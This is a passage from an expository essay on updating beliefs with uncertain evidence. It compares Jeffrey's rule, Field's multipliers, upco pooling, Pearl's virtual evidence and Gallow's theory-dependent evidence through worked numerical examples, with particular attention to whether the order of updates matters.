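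Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that this is a problem for Jeffrey's rule itself. If the order of two experiences shouldn't matter, Wagner's theorem seems to require a fixed Bayes factor for each, as Field proposed, but Garber's example refutes that proposal. The blog post identifies two gaps in the argument. First, Garber's two glances concern the same partition, so "green on one, not green on the other" is impossible and Wagner's theorem doesn't apply. Second, the argument assumes that an experience always bears on the same partition. Seeing a cloth in odd light may tell you only about the light if you already know the cloth is green, but it may tell you about the cloth if you already know about the light.

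The choice of partition also helps with an example from Frank Döring (1999). Two people see a shirt under neon light, and it looks the same bluish green to both. The first was nearly sure it was blue and becomes less sure, while the second thought blue unlikely and now finds it more likely. The Bayes factor for "blue" is therefore below one for the first person and above one for the second. This can happen even if they agree about how each colour would look. Suppose the first person thought the alternative to blue was turquoise, and the second thought it was probably red. The glimpse favours turquoise over blue and blue over red. On a partition into the three colours, both people can use the same multipliers, and their different results for "blue" follow from their different priors.

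### Merging someone else's opinion with your own

Soft evidence often takes the form of another person's opinion. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, you are 40 per cent confident that a candidate will win an election, and then read a column by someone you regard as your equal in competence and information, who puts the chance at 80 per cent. In principle you should condition on the fact that the columnist holds this opinion. But as Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, that requires you to have views in advance about every opinion any such peer might hold.

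Pettigrew and Weisberg study a shortcut that they call Jeffrey pooling. You merge the two probabilities by some formula, and then use Jeffrey's rule to adjust your other beliefs, such as how likely the candidate's party is to win a majority. The obvious formula is linear averaging, which turns 40 and 80 per cent into 60. Easwaran and colleagues defend a different one, multiplicative pooling, which they call *upco*, short for "updating on the credences of others". If your probability is p and your peer's is q, the merged probability is

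pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

For 0.4 and 0.8 this is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73.

Upco multiplies your odds by your peer's odds, q / (1 − q). This is the same calculation as Field's rule with β = q / (1 − q), so it commutes for the same reason. If one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 and another gives a wet lawn 0.6, their odds are 4 and 3/2, the multipliers used above. Upco therefore leads to 18/29, 4/29, 3/29 and 4/29 in both orders. Linear averaging of the same opinions leads to different beliefs in each order.

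| | Start | Upco, either order | Averaging, rain first | Averaging, lawn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet | 0.30 | 0.621 | 0.456 | 0.479 |
| Rain, dry | 0.10 | 0.138 | 0.147 | 0.131 |
| No rain, wet | 0.20 | 0.103 | 0.135 | 0.148 |
| No rain, dry | 0.40 | 0.138 | 0.261 | 0.242 |
| P(rain) | 0.40 | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.610 |
| P(wet) | 0.50 | 0.724 | 0.592 | 0.627 |

Averaging can depend on order even when every opinion is about the same proposition. If you start at 0.4 and meet a peer at 0.8 and then one at 0.2, you move to 0.6 and finish at 0.4. If you meet them the other way round, you move to 0.3 and finish at 0.55, because the last opinion always gets half the weight. Gardiner argues that this is a problem for conciliatory views of disagreement, on which you should move towards a peer's opinion. One remedy is to give the second peer's opinion a weight of only a third, which leads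 to 0.467 in both orders, but then you have to remember how many opinions you have already averaged. Upco doesn't require this count, and it gives 0.4 in both orders because the peers' odds of 4 and 1/4 cancel.

### Why only upco is left

Many other formulas produce Bayes factors that don't depend on order. Pettigrew and Weisberg mention a "stubborn" rule, under which you ignore everyone else's opinion, so that every Bayes factor is one. Another, which they call "upsidedownco", divides your odds by your peer's instead of multiplying them, so that you become less confident of rain when you hear that someone else is confident of it. They rule out such formulas with four conditions:

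- *Monotonicity*: if one of you is at 1/2, the merged probability rises whenever the other's probability does.
- *Uniformity preservation*: if you are both at 1/2, the merged probability is 1/2.
- *Continuity*: the merged probability doesn't jump as either opinion changes gradually.
- *Symmetry*: swapping your opinion with your peer's makes no difference.

Upco is the only rule meeting these conditions that guarantees that Jeffrey pooling commutes for all opinions and every prior that gives all the combinations positive probability. The proof covers any finite number of cells, but two are enough to show the idea. It also relies on an assumption called extensionality, which means that the same formula applies to every proposition and uses only the two probabilities.

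Suppose you give E and F a probability of 1/2 each and are almost certain that they are either both true or both false. If you then update your probability for F, Jeffrey's rule gives E very nearly the same new probability.

Now suppose a peer gives E a probability of 1/2. If you hear this first, uniformity preservation keeps you at 1/2, so the Bayes factor is 1. By Wagner's theorem, it must also be 1 if you hear this after another peer has given F a probability of r. In that case, your probability for E is already very close to f(1/2, r), and merging it with 1/2 must leave it there. Let g(r) = f(1/2, r). By symmetry, merging any x with 1/2 gives g(x), so g(g(r)) = g(r). By monotonicity, g never takes the same value twice, so g(r) = r. A peer's opinion of 1/2 therefore doesn't change yours, and if you are at 1/2, you adopt your peer's opinion.

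Finally, suppose that the first peer gives E a probability of q. If you hear this first, you move from 1/2 to q, a Bayes factor of q / (1 − q). The factor must be the same if you hear it second, when the other peer's opinion has already brought your probability for E to r, or very close to it. Your new odds are then r / (1 − r) times q / (1 − q), which is upco. Continuity removes the "very close", and extends the result to opinions of 0 and 1 wherever upco gives an answer. (It gives none if you are certain of E and your peer is certain that E is false.)

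### How much the conditions assume

Pettigrew and Weisberg call symmetry perhaps the most restrictive of their conditions, because one person often knows more than the other. Their other conditions allow a rule that multiplies your odds by [q / (1 − q)]^w, where q is your peer's probability and w is a positive weight. This Bayes factor depends only on your peer's opinion, so the rule commutes for any w. If your peer's probability is 0.8, your odds quadruple with w = 1 but only double with w = 1/2. In the second case, your probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.57. Commutativity therefore doesn't determine how much weight to give your peer.

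Commutativity does require you to give full weight to your own odds. Geometric pooling, which takes the square root of the product of the two people's odds, gives each person's odds only half weight. Its Bayes factor depends on your prior as well as your peer's opinion, so it doesn't commute. If symmetry also requires giving your peer's odds the same weight as yours, you must multiply the two.

Both opinions should get full weight when the evidence behind them is separate. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), the economist and philosopher Franz Dietrich showed in 2010 that, for opinions about an objective chance, upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. For example, suppose you and a friend both start from Beta(1,1) for a coin's chance of heads. You see three heads and one tail and reach Beta(4,2), while your friend sees two heads and five tails in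 other tosses and reaches Beta(3,6). Multiplying the two densities gives Beta(6,7), the posterior for all eleven tosses.

If you had both watched the same tosses, multiplying would count them twice. If you and a columnist both assign a probability of 0.8 because you read the same poll, upco raises yours to about 0.94 although you have learned nothing new. The same double counting occurs in Garber's tablecloth example, where it comes from a second glance rather than a second person. Easwaran and colleagues defend the kind of increase upco produces, which they call *synergy*, for peers whose evidence probably differs. They offer upco as a heuristic that won't give reasonable results in every case.

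Uniformity preservation is also a stronger assumption than it looks, because a probability of 1/2 can rest on a good deal of evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg's defence of it, that "two empty heads are no better than one", does not cover such cases. Suppose a disease affects 10 per cent of patients like this one. Two doctors run separate tests, which are independent given whether the patient has the disease, and each arrives at a probability of 50 per cent. Each test has raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a Bayes factor of 9, so the two together should raise them to 9:1, or 90 per cent, but Upco gives 50 per cent.

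Upco counts the shared prior twice, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim explain in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). They correct this by multiplying the two odds and dividing once by the prior odds. The corrected rule still commutes, because the Bayes factor is your peer's odds divided by the shared prior odds, which are fixed in advance. It is also symmetric, monotonic and continuous, so the only condition of the uniqueness theorem it fails is uniformity preservation. Dietrich and Christian List use a similar condition in their work on pooling but, according to *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026), think it plausible only when the people share no background information.

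Whether pooling commutes with learning ordinary evidence depends on the pooling formula and on who learns the evidence. Wilson, in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, found that the two don't commute under Adam Elga's Bayesian version of the view that peers deserve equal weight. Suppose your probability is 0.4, your peer's is 0.8, and a fact comes to light that multiplies the odds by 4. The table gives your final probability when you pool before the fact is known and when you pool afterwards.

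| | Both learn it, pool first | Both learn it, pool last | Only you learn it, pool first | Only you learn it, pool last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.857 | 0.834 | 0.857 | 0.764 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.766 |
| Upco | 0.914 | 0.977 | 0.914 | 0.914 |

Upco commutes with evidence that only one person learns, but it counts evidence twice if both people learn it before pooling. Geometric pooling commutes with evidence that both people learn, a property called *external Bayesianity*. Wagner (2010) showed that a pooling method for discrete distributions has this property if and only if it commutes with Jeffrey updates in which everyone in the group uses the same Bayes factors. This equivalence would fail if they used the same target probabilities instead.

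## Can soft evidence be treated as a likelihood?

Field's multiplier commutes, but anyone who uses it still needs a way to determine its value. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, proposed one in a 1988 book on Bayesian networks. Someone who glimpses a cloth in poor light may be unable to describe their impression of it, but they can judge that they would be four times as likely to have that impression if the cloth were green as if it were blue. Pearl's method, called *virtual evidence*, treats the impression as an event the person has learned for certain and conditions on it.

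### Adding a node

Let Y be the uncertain quantity, such as the cloth's colour, and choose a number λ(y) between 0 and 1 for each of its values. Add a yes-or-no variable Z to the model, with

P(Z = yes | Y = y) = λ(y),

and assume that, given Y, Z is independent of everything else in the model. In a Bayesian network, Z is an extra node attached to Y. Conditioning on Z = yes multiplies the probability of each possibility w by λ(y), where y is the value Y takes in w, and divides by the total. Only the ratios between the λ(y) matter, as with Field's multipliers.

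Virtual evidence commutes. A second piece of soft evidence, about Y or another variable, gets its own node Z′. Both updates are then ordinary conditioning in the enlarged model, and conditioning on two propositions that can be true together gives the same beliefs in either order. If Z and Z′ are independent given w, the final probability of w is proportional to λ × λ′ × P(w). *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) proves the same result without the extra nodes, by showing that updating on λ and then on λ′ gives the same result as updating once on their product.

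The last independence assumption justifies multiplying the two numbers, but the updates commute without it. In Garber's example of repeated glances at the tablecloth, the nodes for the glances depend on each other, and the updates still commute.

*Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) uses an extended version of virtual evidence to bring a neural network's predictions into a Bayesian network.

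### A test read in the dark

Jacobs compares Pearl's method with Jeffrey's rule using the example of a medical test. One per cent of people have a disease. The test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 5 per cent of those who don't, so a positive result has probability 5.85 per cent beforehand. A clear positive raises the probability of disease to 15.4 per cent, and a clear negative lowers it to 0.1 per cent. In the example, however, someone reads the result in the dark and is only 80 per cent sure that it is positive.

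Jeffrey's rule sets the probability of a positive test to 0.8 and averages the two posteriors, which gives 0.8 × 15.4 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 12 per cent. Pearl's method adds a node with λ = 0.8 for a positive test and 0.2 for a negative one, which gives a probability of disease of about 3 per cent. The table extends the example to other degrees of certainty.

| Certainty that the test is positive | Disease, by Pearl's method | Disease, by Jeffrey's rule |
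|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5.85% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| 100% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

The two rules give different answers only because they assign different probabilities to a positive test result. Pearl's method multiplies the odds of a positive result by 4, which raises its probability from 5.85 to 19.9 per cent. Jeffrey's rule sets it at 80 per cent, which requires a Bayes factor of about 64. Both rules then update the probability of disease in the same way. The uninformative input is 50 per cent under Pearl's method, because equal likelihoods favour neither result, and 5.85 per cent under Jeffrey's rule, because that is what the person already believed.

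Each kind of input can be converted into the other. Pearl's method gives Jeffrey's answer if each likelihood is the target divided by the current probability, which is 0.8/0.0585 ≈ 13.7 for a positive test and 0.2/0.9415 ≈ 0.21 for a negative one. Their ratio is about 64, and both can be scaled down by the same factor if they have to be probabilities. Jeffrey's rule gives Pearl's answer if the target for a positive test is the 19.9 per cent that Pearl's method produces. Jacobs credits both conversions to Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche, who published them in 2005. The conversions don't make Jeffrey's rule commute, because the divisor is the person's current probability, which an earlier update may have changed.

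Write r(y) for the reported probability of each value y and x for the hypothesis. The two rules are

Pearl: P*(x) = Σ r(y) P(x, y) / Σ r(y) P(y)

Jeffrey: P*(x) = Σ r(y) [P(x, y) / P(y)],

with each sum running over y. As Di Lavore, Román and Széles (2025), in *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative*, put it, the rules differ in when one normalises. Pearl's method does so once, at the end, and Jeffrey's rule does so separately for each value of y before averaging. In their own medical example the answers are 5/13 and 13/35, both roughly 38 per cent. They are so close because a positive test had probability 7/12 beforehand, which isn't far from a half. If all values of y start out equally probable, dividing by P(y) changes nothing and the rules agree.

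### Which reading fits the evidence

The right rule for the dark room depends on how the reader arrived at 80 per cent. If the reader uses a device that reports either result correctly 80 per cent of the time, and it now shows "positive", then 0.8 and 0.2 are likelihoods and the answer is 3 per cent. If the reader has already allowed for how rare positive results are and is still 80 per cent sure, the figure is a posterior and the answer is 12 per cent. Using that posterior in Pearl's method would count the rarity of positives twice. Spyra (2026), in *Evidence or Marginal?*, proves general versions of both claims while analysing a type of artificial neuron whose inputs may be uncertain or missing.

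The same ambiguity arises in physical measurements. Munk and colleagues consider someone who drops a ball to measure gravity and records the fall as 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05. This could describe a distribution for the true time, in which case Jeffrey's rule applies. Or it could mean that the clock showed 0.5 and that its readings scatter around the true time, in which case virtual evidence applies. They note that physicists often attach a "measurement error" to data without saying which they mean.

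Munk and colleagues also point out that virtual evidence is always consistent with the original model, because one can always add another node, while Jeffrey's rule may not be. For instance, a reader cannot coherently plan to end up at least 50 per cent sure of a positive no matter what they see, because their possible final probabilities must average 5.85 per cent.

### What each rule improves

Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, examines what each update improves when we use the new belief about the disease to predict the result of another test on the same patient.

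Pearl's method never lowers the probability of the evidence (the average of λ over the predicted results), because the update shifts belief towards the hypotheses that made the evidence probable. In the dark-room example, the probability that a fresh test would give the same impression rises from 0.235 to 0.246.

Jeffrey's rule never increases the KL divergence of the prediction from the target. In the example, the divergence falls from 1.78 to 1.03, using natural logarithms. It doesn't reach zero because the target applies to the test already taken, while the prediction is for a new test. The probability that a new test would be positive is about 15 per cent, since most people don't have the disease.

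Each rule can worsen the quantity that the other improves. Jacobs gives an example with two hypotheses and three possible observations, using the same numbers as likelihoods and as targets. Jeffrey's rule lowers the probability of the evidence slightly, from 0.3107 to 0.3102, and Pearl's method raises the KL divergence slightly, from 0.238 to 0.240. The guarantee for Jeffrey's rule covers KL divergence but not variation distance, which both rules increase in a variant of the example.

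### Several tests at once

*Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (Jacobs, 2024) extends both rules to a collection of evidence in which items can repeat. In one example, five per cent of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90 per cent of those with it and 40 per cent of those without. Three tests give two positives and one negative.

The Pearl update multiplies the three likelihoods. The product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 with the disease and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 without it, so the probability of disease falls slightly, to 4.3 per cent. The Jeffrey update calculates the posterior for each test separately, 10.6 per cent after a positive and 0.9 per cent after a negative, and averages them in the proportions 2:1, which gives 7.3 per cent.

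Jacobs links the Pearl update with three tests on one patient and the Jeffrey update with tests on separate people. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) makes the same distinction in terms of whether the hidden state is copied for every observation or drawn afresh each time. For three separate people, 7.3 per cent is the chance that one of them, picked at random, has the disease. It is a poor estimate of how common the disease is in the population, because the Jeffrey update ignores the number of tests and gives the same answer for two positives in three as for two thousand in three thousand.

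The Jeffrey update raises the probability of the evidence when the tests are on separate people, and the Pearl update raises it when they are all on one person. For three separate people, the probability of two positives and one negative is 0.3116 under the prior, 0.322 after the Jeffrey update and 0.3081 after the Pearl update. For one person tested three times, it is 0.2858 under the prior, 0.2847 after the Jeffrey update and 0.2861 after the Pearl update. Jacobs sent the problem to about a hundred academics and got seventeen replies. Three of them calculated the probability for separate people but then updated as if for one person, and none of the seventeen used the Jeffrey update.

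Jacobs proves that the order of Pearl updates on two collections doesn't matter, because all the likelihoods are multiplied together. A counterexample shows that order can matter for Jeffrey updates. The first collection has two positives and one negative, and the second has one positive and two negatives. The table gives the probability of disease after both updates. Its last row shows a third rule that Jacobs considers, the *free-energy update*, which comes from a theory of how the brain learns. This rule multiplies likelihoods as Pearl's does, but first raises each one to a power equal to that result's share of the collection.

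| | First collection, then second | Second, then first | All six tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Jeffrey | 5.9% | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| Free energy | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.1% |

Order can't matter within a single collection under any of these rules, because a collection has no order. With the Jeffrey update, order does matter between collections, since the second average starts from the result of the first. The free-energy update multiplies fixed numbers, so it commutes. It isn't sequentially coherent, though, because each test counts as a third of a test in a collection of three and as a sixth in a collection of six.

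### Whole distributions as data

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies. Bayesian studies naturally produce posterior distributions, and Blomstedt and colleagues propose using these distributions as the data. Their model has a parameter θ with prior π(θ), and exchangeable quantities x₁, …, x_J that are independent draws from p(x | θ). In a meta-analysis, xⱼ might be a treatment's effect at hospital j, and θ its typical effect. Study j reports a distribution rⱼ(x) because xⱼ is not observed exactly.

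Where ordinary updating would use the likelihood p(xⱼ | θ), the rule uses its average over the reported distribution:

Lⱼ(θ) = ∫ p(x | θ) rⱼ(x) dx.

The posterior is then

π*(θ) = L₁(θ) × … × L_J(θ) × π(θ) / ∫ L₁(θ) × … × L_J(θ) × π(θ) dθ.

When a report puts all its probability on one value, Lⱼ is the ordinary likelihood and the update reduces to Bayes' theorem. Vaguer reports have less influence. For example, if the hospitals' effects vary around θ with standard deviation τ, and a study reports a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, then Lⱼ is the likelihood of a single observation m with variance τ² + s².

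The proof of order-invariance for exact data still works with Lⱼ(θ) in place of p(xⱼ | θ). The first normalising constant cancels as before, so updating on one report at a time gives the formula above, and swapping two reports only swaps two factors. The proof depends on L₂(θ) being the same function whatever the person believes about θ when the second report arrives. Blomstedt and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the reported distributions don't depend on the distribution being updated. Jeffrey's rule instead finds the posterior for each possible value of the data and then averages those posteriors, so the current beliefs affect each posterior before the averaging.

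For discrete data, the rule is virtual evidence. Each xⱼ has a node Zⱼ attached, with P(Zⱼ = yes | xⱼ = x) = rⱼ(x). The probability of Zⱼ = yes given θ is then the sum of p(x | θ) rⱼ(x) over x, which is Lⱼ(θ). Conditioning on Zⱼ = yes for every j therefore gives the same posterior as the rule, with each reported distribution used as a set of likelihoods.

### Two tosses and two reports

A coin has a Beta(2,2) prior on its chance of heads. Someone who sees two tosses poorly reports a probability of heads of 0.8 for toss 1 and 0.3 for toss 2. Before the reports, the results 11, 10, 01 and 00 (with 1 for heads) have probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. We multiply each of these by the reported probabilities of its two outcomes. The weight of 11 is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.072, and that of 10 is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.112.

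| | Weight, either order | Probability, either order | Jeffrey's rule, toss 1 first | Jeffrey's rule, toss 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.072 | 0.303 | 0.257 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.112 | 0.471 | 0.509 | 0.487 |
| 01 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| 00 | 0.042 | 0.176 | 0.191 | 0.156 |
| Chance that the next toss is heads | | 0.521 | 0.511 | 0.526 |

The four weights add up to 0.238, and updating on one report at a time gives the same total. Whichever report comes first, its normalising constant is 0.5. If the report on toss 1 comes first, the chance of heads on toss 2 rises to 0.56, and the second constant is 0.56 × 0.3 + 0.44 × 0.7 = 0.476. If the report on toss 2 comes first, the chance of heads on toss 1 falls to 0.46, and the second constant is 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.54 × 0.2 = 0.476. In both orders, the product of the two constants is 0.5 × 0.476 = 0.238.

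Exchangeability also holds here. If the reports had been 0.3 for toss 1 and 0.8 for toss 2, the beliefs about the coin would be the same, because Lⱼ depends on the reported number and not on which toss it is about.

### The price

This rule assumes that every report is pure evidence, but reports often reflect the reporter's prior as well. Ten analysts are each assigned a different toss of this coin. None of them sees the result, so each reports a 0.9 probability of heads based on a personal prior. The rule treats the ten reports as ten separate observations and raises the estimated chance of heads from 50 to 84 per cent, close to the 86 per cent that ten observed heads would give.

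Blomstedt and colleagues regard the prior knowledge in a report as a benefit. Some biological models have so many parameters that the data can't settle them all, and a study's conclusions may then rest mostly on expert knowledge. A meta-analysis that used only the data would lose that knowledge. This is a good argument when each study's experts know something particular to that study, but not when all the studies took their prior knowledge from the same textbook. Blomstedt and colleagues' proof that the posterior converges to the true value of θ as reports accumulate also assumes that each reported distribution is itself the likelihood.

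A uniform report, which gives heads a probability of 0.5, has no effect because Lⱼ(θ) = 0.5θ + 0.5(1 − θ) = 0.5 for every θ. This is right for an observer who saw nothing. But suppose a long run of heads has made another head 90 per cent likely. An observer who knows about the run, sees the next toss badly and still reports 50 per cent must have seen something that looked much more like tails than heads, and the rule would ignore that evidence.

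Dividing each report by the prior its author used repairs both faults in the same way as upco. The analysts' reports then give equal likelihoods, 0.9/0.9 for heads and 0.1/0.1 for tails, so the ten empty reports have no effect. The repaired rule still commutes, as long as each author's prior is a fixed number that comes with the report. If the recipient instead divides by their own current probabilities, the rule becomes Jeffrey's, and its results can depend on order again.

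## Is dependence on order a defect in Jeffrey's rule?

Two people who see the same two things in opposite orders have the same information, so they ought to end up with the same beliefs. Conditioning guarantees this, but Jeffrey's rule doesn't. The philosophers Zoltan Domotor, Brian Skyrms, Bas van Fraassen and Frank Döring discussed this problem between 1980 and 1999. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, responded to the charge that dependence on order makes the rule defective.

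The rain example reversed the order of two target probabilities, 0.8 for rain and 0.6 for a wet lawn. The result counts against Jeffrey's rule only if reversing the targets also reverses the order of the evidence.

### Two looks at a jellybean

Lange rejects that premise. Suppose you think a jellybean is 10 per cent likely to be red, and you look at it twice in dim light. The first look raises your probability to 80 per cent and the second raises it to 90. If the two values are swapped, the first look raises it to 90 and the second lowers it to 80. The table shows the Bayes factor for red that each look must have had in each case.

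| | First look | Second look | Both looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.8 to 0.9 | 36 | 2.25 | 81 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 to 0.8 | 81 | 0.44 | 36 |

In the first history, the look that ends at 90 per cent mildly supports red. In the second, the look that ends at 90 very strongly supports red, and the look that ends at 80 is evidence against it. The two histories therefore contain different experiences, rather than the same pair in a different order.

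A critic who holds that the same two looks should have the same total effect in either order should expect the same number twice in the last column. A look's effect may change with its position, as it did in Garber's example of repeated glances, but that would change only how the total is divided between the looks.

So swapped targets aren't a counterexample to the principle. But Lange's reply doesn't show that a person who uses Jeffrey's rule will obey the principle. That depends on which targets the person would choose after each look, and the rule doesn't specify how to choose them.

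Diaconis and Zabell instead reply that a person should check that rigidity holds before each update. They also prove that two orders give the same beliefs if both meet all the targets. If the final probability of rain is 0.78 after a target of 0.8, the person has given up an earlier judgement and should ask whether they meant to. This reply works only for targets on different partitions, because nobody can end up both 80 and 90 per cent sure that the jellybean is red.

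### Are the targets the wrong kind of input?

Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, argues that Lange's reply fails as a general defence of the rule. If the information lies in the experiences and not in the targets, then the inputs to Jeffrey's rule differ from the inputs to conditioning, and that difference is itself a defect. Cassell concludes that the rule is defective either because its inputs don't commute or because the inputs it commutes are of the wrong kind.

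The contrast with conditioning gives this some force. People with quite different beliefs can condition on the same proposition, but a target probability depends partly on what the person already believed, as Carnap complained to Jeffrey. Lange keeps the experiences the same, but Jeffrey's rule never uses them directly.

In an example from *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, someone looks at tea leaves and becomes confident that the stock market will collapse, despite having had no reason to think that tea leaves predict it. The new belief is irrational, but Jeffrey's rule would adjust the person's other beliefs to fit it, just as it would after a glimpse of a cloth. Huttegger (2024) points out in *Superconditioning* that people can also condition on a worthless proposition, but then it is usually easy to identify the proposition and reject it.

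How serious this is depends on what the rule is used for. As a full account of learning from experience, it lacks the part that connects experiences with targets. Someone who only wants to know how a new judgement about rain should affect their beliefs about the lawn doesn't need that part, but without it the rule can't guarantee that the order of experiences won't matter.

### Weisberg's dilemma

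Lange's defence leaves in place a weaker requirement, that the same experiences should have the same total effect in either order. Weisberg argued in 2009 that even this conflicts with *confirmational holism*, the view that the right response to an experience can depend on one's background beliefs. If you know that the light is tinted red, a jellybean's red appearance is much weaker evidence that it is red. If you discover the tint only afterwards, you should lose the confidence you gained from its appearance. Philosophers call this *undercutting*, where a discovery removes the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false.

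Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* gives a numerical version. Sabeen is about to see a cube that is equally likely to be red or green. She is 90 per cent sure that the lighting is normal. Otherwise there is a trick light, which can make a cube of either colour look red or green. A die roll determined the lighting and a coin toss determined the colour, so she regards the two as independent. The cube looks red, and her probability for red rises to 95 per cent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95), because red is certain if the lighting is normal and still 50 per cent likely if it isn't. She then looks up and sees the trick light, so her probability for red should go back to 50 per cent.

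Weisberg's argument, applied to Sabeen, runs as follows.

1. Before she looks at the cube, the probability of a trick light is 10 per cent given that the cube is red, and 10 per cent given that it is green.
2. Suppose that the look bears directly only on the colour, so she applies Jeffrey's rule to the partition "red" and "green". Rigidity keeps both of those conditional probabilities at 10 per cent.
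3. Lighting and colour are therefore still independent for her after the look. Seeing the trick light doesn't change her probability for red, which stays at 95 per cent.
4. Suppose instead that she sees the trick light first. If the look always supplies the same input, a Bayes factor of 19 for red, she again ends at 95 per cent. The updates commute, but she is nearly sure of the colour because of a look that she knows to be worthless.
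5. If the input depends on what she believes about the lighting, the look has a Bayes factor of 1 once she knows about the trick light, and she ends at 50 per cent. This is the right answer in this order, but in the other order she still ends at 95, so the experiences don't commute.

| Final probability of red | Cube first, then trick light | Trick light first, then cube |
|---|---|---|
| The look always supplies the same input | 0.95 | 0.95 |
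| The input depends on background beliefs | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| What holism requires | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Field's β belongs in the first row. Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest thinking of it as the odds a person would set from sensory experience without any prior information. Such odds can't account for the trick light.

The same dilemma arises for strict conditioning if Sabeen learns from the look that the cube is red. Conditioning on that makes her certain it is red, and seeing the trick light afterwards can't make her less certain. If she sees the trick light first, a holist will say that she doesn't learn from the look that the cube is red, so she stays at 50 per cent. Conditioning on two given propositions still commutes, but the order of her experiences matters because it changes which propositions she learns.

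### What did the look bear on?

A natural reply is that Sabeen learned only that the cube *looks* red. Suppose the trick light is as likely to make the cube look red as green, whatever its colour. Before she looks, the probability of "looks red" is 0.5, made up of 0.45 from normal lighting with a red cube and 0.05 from the trick light. Conditioning on "looks red" raises the probability that the cube is red to 0.475/0.5 = 0.95 and leaves the probability of the trick light at 0.1. If she then sees the trick light, the probability of red returns to 0.5. The opposite order gives the same result.

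Gallow says this only moves the problem. Sabeen might discover that someone has given her a drug that makes her unreliable about how things look to her. Before the experiment, whether she had taken the drug was independent of how the cube would look, so the argument applies again to "the cube looks red". If she retreats to "the cube seems to look red", a drug that makes her unreliable about that raises the same problem. Anyone who thinks that beliefs about appearances can't be undercut can stop at "the cube looks red", and Gallow doesn't try to persuade them otherwise.

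Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, blames the choice of partition. Jeffrey's rule applies only where rigidity holds, and here it fails for "red" and "green", because after the look the probability of a trick light should fall from 10 to about 5 per cent given a red cube and rise to 100 per cent given a green one. Wagner argues that on an appropriate partition the rule allows later discoveries to undercut an experience exactly as Weisberg demands.

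A partition with three cells is enough for Sabeen's case: normal lighting with a red cube, normal lighting with a green cube, and the trick light. The look multiplies the probabilities of these cells by 2, 0 and 1, taking them from 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 to 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Red and green stay equally likely within the last cell, so red has probability 0.95, which falls to 0.5 when she sees the trick light. If she sees the trick light first, only the last cell is left, and multiplying its probability by 1 leaves red at 0.5. The updates commute because the multipliers are fixed, so seeing the trick light undercuts the evidence from the look in either order.

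The dilemma therefore depends on assuming that the look bears only on the colour. But Sabeen needs a partition that distinguishes everything that could undercut the look, so the drug would require another cell with its own multiplier. She can add a cell for any possibility she has thought of, but a holist may doubt that anyone can list them all in advance, and the problem remains for any she leaves out.

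Weisberg extended the argument in 2014 to ranking theory and Dempster–Shafer theory, two rivals to probability as an account of belief. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that undercutting is a problem for either theory or for Jeffrey's rule. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, instead gives up rigidity. Yablo's rule lets an experience change both the probability of E and the probabilities, given E, of the different ways E could be true.

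### Evidence that depends on a theory

Gallow's solution changes the form of the input. Sabeen's look supplies a list of conditions: if the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if there is a trick light, she has no evidence about the colour. In general, an experience pairs each background theory tᵢ in a partition with a piece of evidence eᵢ. The person conditions on eᵢ within each theory, while keeping the probabilities of the theories unchanged:

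P*(A) = P(A | t₁ and e₁) P(t₁) + … + P(A | tₙ and eₙ) P(tₙ).

This gives Sabeen a probability of 95 per cent for red, which falls to 50 per cent after she sees the trick light. If every theory agrees about the evidence, a single trivial theory is enough, and the rule reduces to conditioning.

The input isn't the same as learning the proposition "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". That proposition rules out only a green cube in normal lighting. Conditioning on it would raise the probability of a trick light from 10 to 18 per cent, although the cube looking red is no evidence of one. Gallow shows that a person who updated this way would lose money. Whichever colour the cube looked, their probability for normal lighting would drop from 9/10 to 9/11. A bookmaker could sell them a bet paying $110 on normal lighting for $99, wait until they had looked, and buy it back for $90.

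Gallow's rule doesn't commute when it is applied to one experience at a time. Suppose a building has a north pipe and a south pipe, each with a gauge that shows whether the pipe is frozen. Three theories are equally likely: only the north gauge is broken, only the south gauge is broken, or both work. Gauges break only in hard frosts, which freeze both pipes. If both gauges work, each pipe has an even chance of being frozen. The display of a broken gauge is not evidence of anything. Both gauges now show "frozen".

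If you read the north gauge first, you condition on "the north pipe is frozen" within the theories on which that gauge works. This shifts probability from "both work" to "the south gauge is broken". Reading the south gauge then shifts some probability from "both work" to "the north gauge is broken". You finish at 44 per cent for a broken south gauge and 42 per cent for a broken north gauge. If you read the south gauge first, the two figures are swapped.

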